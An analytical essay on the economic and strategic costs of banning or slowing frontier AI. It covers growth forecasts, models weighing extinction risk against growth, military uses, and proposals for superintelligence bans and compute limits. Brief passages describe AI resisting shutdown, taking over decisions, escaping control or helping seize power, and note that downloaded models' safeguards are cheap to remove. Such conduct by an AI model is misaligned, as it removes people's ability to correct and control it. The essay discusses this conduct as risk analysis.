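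Revenue also excludes what users gain beyond the price they pay. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, PYMNTS reports, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users. The rest, more than a billion people, pay nothing. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure this benefit by asking Americans how much they would want to be paid to go without generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98, which implied a benefit of $97 billion in 2024 for American users alone. Forgoing today's AI would cost users roughly this much, although people are not very good at answering such questions, and use has grown a great deal since.

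Businesses are buying AI too. More than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September 2026, according to Khaleej Times. To serve such customers and build better systems, Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, by blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's count (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). That is about 12 times its yearly revenue at the latest rate. This spending shows what companies expect from AI, but it is a cost, not a benefit. Much of the money could go to something else if governments announced a halt before companies spent it.

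The gains in productivity are harder to find. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that customer support workers resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour with an AI assistant. But in a trial that METR, a group that tests AI systems, ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools, while believing the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved since then. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had almost no effect on workers' pay or hours in the first two years.

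Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) find in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that AI's effects on the overall labour market have been small so far, even though its use has grown quickly. They say the effects could stay small or could be the start of a much larger change.

Khaleej Times reports that technology shares fell worldwide in October 2026 as investors questioned whether data centres and chips would pay off soon. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that OpenAI's sales were no higher at the end of November than two months earlier, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20 per cent below its own projections. But OpenAI had cut its prices sharply, so customers may have been using more AI for the same money.

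### How much growth is at stake

Under a freeze or a slowdown, states would give up some current revenue but much more future growth. Economists' estimates of that growth differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He starts from an estimate that AI could affect about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23 per cent of that within ten years, which leaves 4.6 per cent of all work. AI would cut the cost of this work by about 14 per cent. Multiplying the three gives the gain in productivity:

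*0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or about 0.7 per cent over ten years*

National income would rise by somewhat more, because companies would also invest. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) puts Acemoglu's forecast of the gain in GDP at less than 2 per cent over the decade. The method's weakness is that its estimates of savings come from experiments with 2023 systems, and Acemoglu expected little from AI in scientific research within ten years. If later systems can do much more of the work, the first two numbers in the multiplication rise, and so does the estimated gain.

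Estimates from banks and other economists are higher. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI would add 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, and one by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek of 2.8 points.

Korinek and colleagues built a model of the American economy and varied how much work AI can do and how fast companies adopt it, without assigning probabilities to the results. In their modest scenario, GDP in 2030 is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI. It is 8.3 per cent higher in the middle scenario and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one, where the economy is by then growing at 15 per cent a year. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected AI to do, and the typical answers produced a result close to the middle scenario. The paper's publisher, Anthropic's own research institute, has an interest in people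 taking large effects seriously.

A few forecasters expect growth far beyond this. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* cites two former OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei, who gives a figure of 10 to 15 per cent a year, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who claims 30 per cent or more. The argument for such rates is that growth today depends on people, whose numbers rise slowly. If AI could do all the work that people do, including research, an economy could add workers by building more chips and robots, then use the income they produced to build still more. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* describes one definition of transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year, about ten times the present rate.

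Sceptics answer that an economy can grow only as fast as its slowest essential part. If AI designs a drug in an afternoon but the clinical trial still takes six years, patients wait six years. Korinek and colleagues assume that research needs physical work that AI cannot yet do, and so find that AI's help with new ideas raises labour productivity by less than 1 per cent by 2030, even in the extreme scenario. Their model leaves out some ways AI research could speed itself up, and they call this result a likely lower bound.

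### The price of a year's delay

These forecasts make it possible to estimate what a slowdown would cost. Suppose AI adds a certain amount, *b*, to yearly growth, and that a treaty makes it arrive a year late. Output in each later year is then smaller by a factor of *e*^(−*b*), which is close to 1 − *b* when *b* is small. So:

*yearly loss from a one-year delay ≈ growth boost × world output*

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year.

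| AI's boost to yearly growth | Yearly loss | Loss per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $120 billion | $15 |
| 1 percentage point | $1.2 trillion | $145 |
| 10 percentage points | $12 trillion | $1,450 |

The first row is close to Acemoglu's forecast. If he is right, delaying AI by a year would cost the world about as much each year as nine governments now spend on nuclear weapons. The last row roughly matches Amodei's forecast, under which the loss would be a tenth of world output.

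The loss recurs every year for as long as the boost lasts. If AI raised growth for ten years and then stopped, the delayed economy would catch up in the eleventh, but it would never catch up if the boost were permanent. Longer delays cause larger losses. After a ten-year delay, world output would be 1 per cent lower than otherwise with the smallest boost, about 10 per cent lower with the middle one and 63 per cent lower with the largest. People would still be richer than they are now in all three cases, because the rest of the economy would keep growing.

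### Setting danger against growth

The cost of restraint also depends on the danger avoided. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist and one of Korinek's co-authors, has done the most to measure both in the same units. His *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that Americans each place on their own lives when they accept or refuse small risks. At that rate, a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of death.

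The same value gives a break-even point for delay. American output is about $31 trillion a year. If AI would add one percentage point to growth for ten years, a one-year delay costs the United States about $310 billion a year, or $3.1 trillion over the decade. Removing a one-in-a-thousand chance that all 340 million Americans die is worth $3.4 trillion, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by about 0.1 percentage points. If AI would add only 0.1 points to growth, lowering the risk by 0.01 points would be enough. If it would add 10 points, the risk would have to fall by 1 to 1.5 points.

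These numbers are small compared with the chances of catastrophe that many AI researchers give, but a delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger. Kokotajlo told Axios that a later arrival of superintelligence would give society more time to solve the problems it brings (Axios' *First look*). If developers used the extra year as they used the last one, or if less careful developers used it to catch up, the world would lose the growth and still face the risk.

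In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long a society should go on using an AI that makes everyone 10 per cent richer each year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing them all. He says plainly that he made up the 1 per cent. The society should continue as long as

*yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth*

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. In the United States it is about $250,000, against consumption of about $40,000, so the multiple is roughly 6. One per cent times 6 is 6 per cent, which is less than 10, so the gamble begins. As people grow richer they have more to lose, and they should stop once the multiple reaches 10.

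How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money matters less to people as they get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling a rich person's income pleases them as much as doubling a poor person's. The multiple then rises so slowly that society runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, a rich person gains much less from doubling their income, and society stops after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly danger is 2 per cent instead of 1, society should never start, whatever the value of γ, because the danger times the starting multiple of 6 is 12 per cent, more than the 10 per cent growth rate.

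Jones then treats AI as a single gamble that people take once, and works out the largest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| γ | 10 per cent growth | Unlimited wealth at once | 10 per cent growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because consuming more can make someone who already lives well only so much happier. Longer life can justify more risk, because a person who might live to 200 instead of 100 would gain years of life, which is also what they stand to lose. The strongest economic argument for hurrying therefore rests more on medicine than on income.

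Jones's model has one planner choosing for humanity, so it estimates what would be lost if everyone held back, and it leaves out rivals. It also leaves out the option of waiting until the danger has fallen and then going ahead, which Jones says may be the best course.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, divide the danger into steps. AI that can do every valuable task better than people may or may not arrive (probability *p₁*). If it does, it may take over the important decisions (*p₂*). It may then have goals that conflict with human survival from the start (*p₃*), or have good goals at first that go wrong later, when nobody can correct them (*p₄*). The probability of doom, meaning extinction or permanent loss of control, is

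*p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄*

If AI has already arrived and taken over, and the last two probabilities are 30 per cent each, the chance of doom is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 51 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner think explosive growth requires such a takeover, because human managers and officials would otherwise slow it down. They assume growth of 1.75 per cent a year without a takeover and between 5 and 40 per cent with one. This makes a ban on superintelligence look more attractive than a ban on all AI, since systems that people still control would raise growth somewhat without the danger the two economists study.

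With growth of 30 per cent a year after a takeover and γ at 2, Growiec and Prettner conclude that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than one in 100,000, a limit thousands of times stricter than Jones's 4.9 per cent. The difference seems to come mainly from the level of consumption they start from. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive, and their results follow only if people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. This looks like an income in dollars divided by a minimum of one dollar a year. People that rich would gain almost nothing from consuming more. If people instead start at 50 times the minimum, roughly Jones's ratio between the United States and the poorest countries, the same equations give a maximum risk of about 1 per cent.

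Their other main result depends less on this choice. With γ at 1, the value most favourable to taking risks, they find that people who could have safe superintelligence would give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. Starting at 50 times the minimum lowers that share to about 75 per cent.

Jones's 2025 paper reaches a milder conclusion about spending. In most of the cases he tried, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on making AI safer was worthwhile, even if people cared nothing for future generations. Stanford GSB (2026) translates this into more than $310 billion a year for the United States. By coincidence, a one-year delay would cost the country the same amount each year if AI added one percentage point to growth.

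### The case against waiting

About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from diseases of old age that a sufficiently capable AI might learn to treat. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work did much to make AI risk a serious subject, uses these deaths to argue against long delays. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest example, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and might have 1,400 with it, if medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Building it would then raise life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe is above 97 per cent.

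The example compares superintelligence soon with no superintelligence ever. When Bostrom allows for a delay that makes AI safer, he often favors moving quickly until the systems are nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using them fully. He also counts only people alive now. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counted everyone who might ever live and reached the opposite conclusion. Each second of delay in settling space would prevent an enormous number of possible lives, but extinction would prevent all of them, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Much of the disagreement about delay depends on whether future people count.

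Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, objects to delaying AI because growth compounds. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), he writes that if the American economy had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, the United States would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was. He has also argued that detailed stories of doom deserve little weight because nobody can foresee how AI will turn out, and that China might take the lead if the United States held back.

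Cowen's example is about growth that stays lower for 120 years, so it is a stronger argument against a permanent freeze than against a few years' delay. He also expects AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, because people and institutions adapt slowly. By the calculation above, a one-year delay would then cost the world about $600 billion a year, a large sum but only half a per cent of world output.

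The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* disputes that a slowdown would feel like a sacrifice. Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s and stays there while researchers work on safety. Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's economy, in which output grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33 and governments have to limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and the rest live on a dividend paid from the proceeds of AI.

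On these assumptions, slowing down would still mean giving up a lot of growth, since an economy with superintelligence would presumably grow even faster. But people would be giving up wealth they had never had, while becoming richer faster than anyone in history.

The growth figures are very high, however. An economy that grew by 80 per cent a year from 2033 to 2039 would become about 60 times larger and need mines, power stations and factories to match. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, suggests 30 to 60 per cent a year as more likely. Even the lower end of that range is twice the rate in Korinek's extreme scenario. If the forecast is far too high, the main claim still holds in a weaker form, because delaying AI would cost little if it added little to growth.

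As Jones points out, the dangerous cases and the profitable ones are largely the same, because AI that could make everyone many times richer is also the AI most likely to escape control. A government that assumes explosive growth when estimating the cost of a treaty therefore cannot reasonably assume modest systems when estimating the danger. Kokotajlo puts the chance of catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments follow his plan. By Jones's figures for γ of 2, that risk is too high to accept for income alone, but acceptable if AI also doubles life expectancy.

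### Military value

None of these estimates includes AI's contribution to military power, because that contribution has no market price. Much of its value comes from reading and sorting information. Militaries collect far more satellite images, drone footage and intercepted messages than analysts can look at, and since 2017 the US Defense Department's Project Maven has used AI to pick out objects in the images and footage.

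AI is also useful for breaking into computers and for defending them. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers succeeded in a few cases, but AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Earlier that year, AI systems in a contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, searched widely used software for planted flaws and also found 18 that nobody had planted.

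Growiec and Prettner note that a drone that chooses its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link, and that waiting for human approval slows a weapon's reaction. An army that insists on human control may lose to one that does not, so each side has a reason to drop the rule first.

Most of these uses need only existing AI or something slightly better, so they could continue under a ban on superintelligence and, for the most part, under a freeze. Governments worry more about what a rival could do with a long lead. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Aschenbrenner compares the possible effect to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of two or three decades defeated Iraq's large army in weeks with few losses. He thinks superintelligence could create such a gap within a few years.

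Most of the military value of frontier AI comes from being ahead, so a country would lose much less of it by stopping if its rivals stopped too. But a freeze would preserve the leader's advantage, and a slowdown would give the follower time to catch up, so each side has a reason to reject the version the other prefers. The leading nuclear powers had an easier choice because they could reduce their arsenals and still be able to destroy each other.

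Kokotajlo sees another difference, which favours restraint on AI. A government's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off in its own territory by accident, and a president cannot easily use them to become a dictator. But he thinks an advanced AI might turn on the country that built it, or help a small group there seize power. A leader who believed this would want AI much less as a weapon, though one who trusted the engineers to keep control would see mainly the advantage.

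### Who would pay

Very few countries can build frontier AI. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI systems it counted, and China about 15 per cent. Nearly all the leading developers are in these two countries.

Other countries could promise not to build frontier AI and lose little, as long as they could still buy access to it. A hospital in Kenya or a bank in Portugal can use an American model over the internet, much as the United Arab Emirates has uranium enriched abroad for its reactors. These countries would pay foreign companies and depend on them for access. A supplier could cut off that access in minutes, whereas a reactor holds enough fuel for a year or more. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce this risk, though they are usually somewhat less capable than the best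 models.

A country can buy access to frontier AI only while somebody else is building it. If the United States and China agreed to slow or stop development, every country would wait longer for better systems. The two produce a little over 40 per cent of world output, so if the benefits of AI were proportional to output, the rest of the world would bear more than half of the loss from a delay. People in poor countries would have little say in the decision, even though Jones's model implies that they would accept more risk for growth than people in rich countries, because extra income means more to them.

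That loss would be spread over billions of people, few of whom would notice the absence of $145 a year they had never received, but the companies and their investors would notice their losses at once. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion in its initial public offering, and that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's target is about 20 times its annualized revenue, so most of it depends on systems that do not yet exist. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's main plan is to have AI help build its own successors, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this fails. A treaty that forbade this plan would wipe out much of what shareholders had paid for, and would also hurt chip makers, data centre builders and their lenders.

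Nuclear contractors also have programmes to defend, but they sell to governments that have already decided to keep the bomb. In countries that gave it up, the industry was small or had never existed. South Africa's weapons programme had no customers or shareholders.

The AI industry can spend heavily to protect its interests. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI laws. But the industry is not united, and in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation.

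Some workers might support restraint because rapid AI progress would leave them worse off. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five people in office and professional jobs is unemployed by 2030, and wages in those jobs are 11.5 per cent lower than they would be without AI. Workers' share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages in other jobs, such as building and electrical work, are 34 per cent higher, so workers would not all take the same side.

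Even companies that worry about the danger have reason to keep developing frontier AI while others do. Amodei called in 2026 for the industry to slow down, but Mowshowitz takes the prospectus of Amodei's company to mean that it will not slow down alone, which is what Dasdan's argument would predict.

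## Can the dangerous part of AI be separated from the valuable part?

Forgoing superintelligence might cost as little income as forgoing nuclear weapons did, if governments could ban it and leave the rest of AI alone. If they cannot tell where the dangerous part begins, they will have to ban useful systems too, and lose the income each would have produced.

### Why some technologies are easier to limit

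Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, yet states have agreed to limit some weapons and not others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace part of the difference to a problem with information. A state will not limit its own weapons unless it can check that its rivals are limiting theirs. But it will not admit a rival's inspectors if they would learn too much about its other weapons or its industries. Some agreements fail because no amount of inspection satisfies both concerns.

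How closely states must inspect each other depends on distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian one. Vaynman and Volpe consider whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether manufacturers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that no freighter carries, so a rival can count battleships from a distance. Inspectors have to go inside a uranium enrichment plant, because one that supplies reactors looks much like one that supplies bombs.

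How much an inspection might reveal depends on integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Integration is high when a technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Inspectors checking that a drone factory made no armed drones would also see how the country builds its other military drones, and might learn trade secrets about commercial ones. Inspectors in a nuclear plant, by contrast, learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

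| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since 1970 | Agreement possible with limited inspection, as with warships |
| Hard to tell apart | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection, as with nuclear technology | A "dead zone", as with cyber weapons and drones |

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They wrote a case study of each and rated it high or low on both properties. A few technologies changed category over time, so there were 29 cases in total.

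The results mostly fit. Both cases with the best prospects produced agreements. The five in the dead zone produced only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Of the six that were hard to tell apart but had few uses, three led to agreements, on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons. The other 16 were mostly conventional weapons that are easy to recognise and have many uses. States limited many of these but usually relied on their own intelligence services to catch cheating or restricted where inspectors could go.

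The most convincing evidence comes from technologies whose military and civilian versions became easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet Union launched its missiles and space rockets from the same sites, using the same boosters, so the United States asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. American analysts could now tell them apart without visiting, so the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries signed SALT I in 1972.

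Dangerous satellites became harder to tell apart from harmless ones. In the 1960s, satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could usually work out what each Soviet one was for. By the late 1970s, ordinary military forces depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans could not find a way to prove it was harmless. Hostility between the two governments cannot fully explain these failures, because they signed missile treaties in 1979 and 1987.

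The totals are weaker evidence. Vaynman and Volpe knew which talks had succeeded when they graded the technologies, and a few different grades would change the pattern. They also left out semiconductors and high-performance computers because neither is a weapon. They would have graded both as hard to distinguish and widely used, but they say that including such technologies would have overstated the support for their theory, since states had little reason to limit them. The study therefore contains no case in which states tried to limit computing power and failed.

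### Where AI falls

Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military nuclear technology as hard to tell apart, whereas Klyman and Piliero see a sharp line between them. Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted intrusive inspections because nuclear technology has so few uses. West German officials feared industrial espionage but raised no concern about military secrets outside the nuclear industry.

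Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. Military and civilian systems will look alike because any sign of their purpose will be buried in the software, and both the armed forces and the economy will depend on them. States will therefore need to inspect each other's AI very closely but will refuse to allow such inspections. Vaynman and Volpe suggest agreements on how states use AI instead of on what they possess, although a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

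Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is more hopeful about the hardware, placing the compute used for frontier AI somewhere between missiles in silos and biotechnology. A cluster of thousands of chips is fairly easy to find because it is a large industrial site that needs power, cooling and parts from a handful of suppliers. Its use is much harder to judge. Just as a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, a cluster can serve customers one day and analyse intelligence the next. An inspector who checked the size of a training run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power in an emergency.

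Vaynman and Volpe's prediction is about telling military AI from civilian AI. A limit on how capable any system may be would apply to both, so nobody would have to tell them apart. Nuclear inspectors already work partly this way, since they can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium without knowing what the uranium is for. For AI, the difficulty would be finding a measure that tracks danger as well as enrichment does. Inspectors would still see secrets, so a capability limit would solve only half of the problem.

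### The case that AI cannot be divided

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe three differences between AI and nuclear technology in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025). AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important strategic use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI has no essential ingredient that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium and enriched uranium. A country gains from AI gradually as its systems improve, whereas even one crude nuclear weapon transforms its position in the world.

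If AI gradually becomes more valuable as it advances, there is no obvious place to stop, and a government that stops at any point gives up further benefits. Horowitz and Kahn allow one possible exception. Superintelligence might give its first builder a lasting advantage, which would make it more like nuclear weapons, although they call this idea ambiguous and unproven. The exception matters because advocates of a narrow ban want to forbid superintelligence specifically.

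Horowitz and Kahn also argue that chip controls will matter less if freely available models just behind the frontier can do most commercial and military work. They give this as a reason to doubt that controls would succeed, but such models would also make restraint easier, since most users would lose little by going without the very best systems.

Klyman and Piliero argue that AI has no separate "mode" for harmful work. A system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at an American drug company showed that a small change can turn drug-design software to harmful use. Their software designed molecules and penalized those likely to be poisonous. When they made it reward toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of the molecules, and doing so would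 have been much harder than listing them.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* adds that a ban on systems able to design a deadly virus would also stop people from using them to design vaccines. This is a strong objection to banning a model because someone might misuse it. A developer could instead keep the model on its own computers, refuse dangerous requests and give only approved laboratories full access. This would keep most of the benefit, although some users would get round the refusals. This approach fails once anyone can download the model, because removing the safeguards costs little money.

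Dasdan makes the strongest claim, that civilian and military AI are "completely inseparable". The same models, training methods and hardware serve both, so a country that stopped military AI would have to stop commercial AI too, which he calls suicidal for its productivity. He contrasts this with nuclear technology, where the level of enrichment separates the two uses.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are less separable than Dasdan suggests, since the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for both reactors and weapons. He shows that governments cannot easily ban military AI and keep civilian AI, but this does not rule out allowing all AI up to some level and forbidding anything beyond it.

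### Banning only superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, wants governments to prohibit only superintelligence, which he describes as fully autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and that no human could control. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that governments should let other AI development continue because AI in general is vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill along these lines, which would also require Britain to seek an international ban.

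If superintelligence would be uncontrollable, a ban would give up nothing worth having, argues Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. He writes that a nuclear weapon obeys its owner, whereas a superintelligent system could resist being shut down, so no state has an interest in anyone building one. But this argument can only lead to a ban if governments believe it. In September President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence." Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he did not know the term had a specific meaning. He had ordered officials to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence".

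Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, offers a more precise boundary in Keep The Future Human. He would forbid systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could still build "oracles" that answer questions but take no action, specialised tools that outperform people at one task, and general systems no better than people.

This would leave a lot of AI in use. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind that cannot hold a conversation, has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins. But specialised tools aren't automatically safe, as Urbina's experiment showed. An oracle is also easy to turn into a system that acts on its own. A short program can run its answers as commands on a computer, feed back the results and prompt it for the next command. A developer could therefore stay within Aguirre's boundary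 while a customer crossed it.

The hardest part is writing the boundary into law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban on superintelligence. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that chatbots already on sale meet this definition. The bill they introduced later that month instead defined it as AI that exceeds people across most domains, or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity.

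Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that a ban would stop models from improving at all, because superintelligence has no technical, scientific or legal definition. That does not quite follow, because laws often restrict things that are only vaguely defined. But companies would probably avoid any work that a vague ban might cover, especially when some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The ban would then also keep companies from building systems it was never meant to forbid.

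The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors said in their press release that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason argues that, by the sponsors' description, the bill would outlaw today's leading systems.

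One reason to draw the line so early is that, if AI can improve itself, a system safely below the limit might help build one above it within months. A government that waits for superintelligence to appear may therefore act too late. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who campaigns for a ban, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that governments should first prohibit superintelligence and then negotiate over its "dual-use precursors", according to openparliament.ca. He thus concedes that some of what leads to superintelligence is valuable. The ability to write and test software, for example, is one of the main things customers pay for, and writing and testing software is also much of the work of AI research.

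A model might also cross the limit before anyone noticed. Aguirre observes in Keep The Future Human that general systems can do many things nobody explicitly trained them to do, so developers discover some of a system's abilities only after they have built it. Customers and developers then find ways to make it more capable. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that giving a finished model tools or better instructions often improved it as much as training it with five times the compute would have, and sometimes as much as training it with twenty times the compute. Developers could reduce this danger by training in small steps, testing at each one and leaving a wide margin below the limit, but a wider margin would rule out more systems that are useful.

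UNSW BusinessThink's *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* argues that AI has already helped to diagnose disease and speed up research without superintelligence. This shows that AI below that level is valuable, but not how much more value superintelligence would add. The AI Futures Project's scenario of enormous growth before superintelligence suggests that most of the income could come from AI below that level. Bostrom's hope of greatly extending life depends more on going beyond it. A ban that began at the level of human experts would probably sacrifice little income for a long time, while one that began with AI that speeds up research would forbid products that people are buying now.

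### Limiting training compute

Compute is easier to measure than intelligence. The amount used in a training run, counted in arithmetic operations, is

*chips × operations per second × share of capacity in use × seconds*

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of 2023, performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a large training run might achieve 40 per cent of that rate. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 32,000 of these chips for three months and draw around 45 megawatts, so it would be hard to hide. The European Union already applies extra safety rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a Californian law does so above 10²⁶. Neither law forbids such models, but a treaty could ban training above a similar threshold.

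A ceiling of 10²⁶ would be below the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about five times as much to train Grok 4, which it released in 2025. It would also become less strict every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Epoch AI found that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed for a language model of a given quality halved about every eight months. If that continued, governments would have to lower the ceiling to keep out the same models:

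| Years after the agreement | Ceiling that keeps out the same models | H100 chips needed for three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | 4,000 |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10²³ | 180 |

After five years, inspectors would be looking for a training run that fits in one room, and the limit on compute would forbid work that universities and ordinary companies do. The trend toward needing less compute may not last, and a limit would slow it, since researchers find many improvements by experimenting on large clusters. But the trend is still the main reason a limit works better for some years than for decades.

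Developers can also improve results without more training by letting a finished model work longer on each problem. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 76 per cent on a set of visual puzzles, and 88 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute to answer. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign but not a measure of what a system can do. He thinks it is still worth monitoring in the near term because a large training run leaves evidence before the model is finished.

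### Using AI instead of improving it

In Townhall, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute proposes that each frontier developer devote at least 75 per cent of its compute to serving users rather than building successor models. By one estimate he cites, the share is now below 40 per cent. Meta has already pledged to put most of its compute into serving people.

Limiting development to 25 per cent of a company's compute looks like the kind of restraint that gives up the least, because customers would get more of the systems they already use. At first it would cut the compute for development by more than half, from at least 60 per cent of the total. But once the company's total compute had grown 2.4 times, development would have as much as before. Anthropic's commitments to buy compute suggest that this growth might not take long.

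Serving users is also hard to distinguish from improving AI. When a company's engineers ask a model to write code for its successor, the chips do the same work as when a customer asks for code. Developers also train models by having them attempt millions of tasks and rewarding the successes, and most of the computation goes into running the model, as it does when serving users. An auditor would have to know who was asking and why, which again raises the difficulty Vaynman and Volpe describe.

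### Chips and fissile material

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons, but they agree that both depend on scarce physical inputs. Miotti wants the West to use its control over chips to enforce a ban. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre proposes that countries able to make advanced chips agree on limits, report their AI computation to an agency like the IAEA, and restrict exports to countries that don't join.

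| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Producers | 31 states have been able to make it | One company in Taiwan makes most of them |
| Other uses | Reactors and some research | Almost all AI, and much scientific computing |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | Falls as methods improve |
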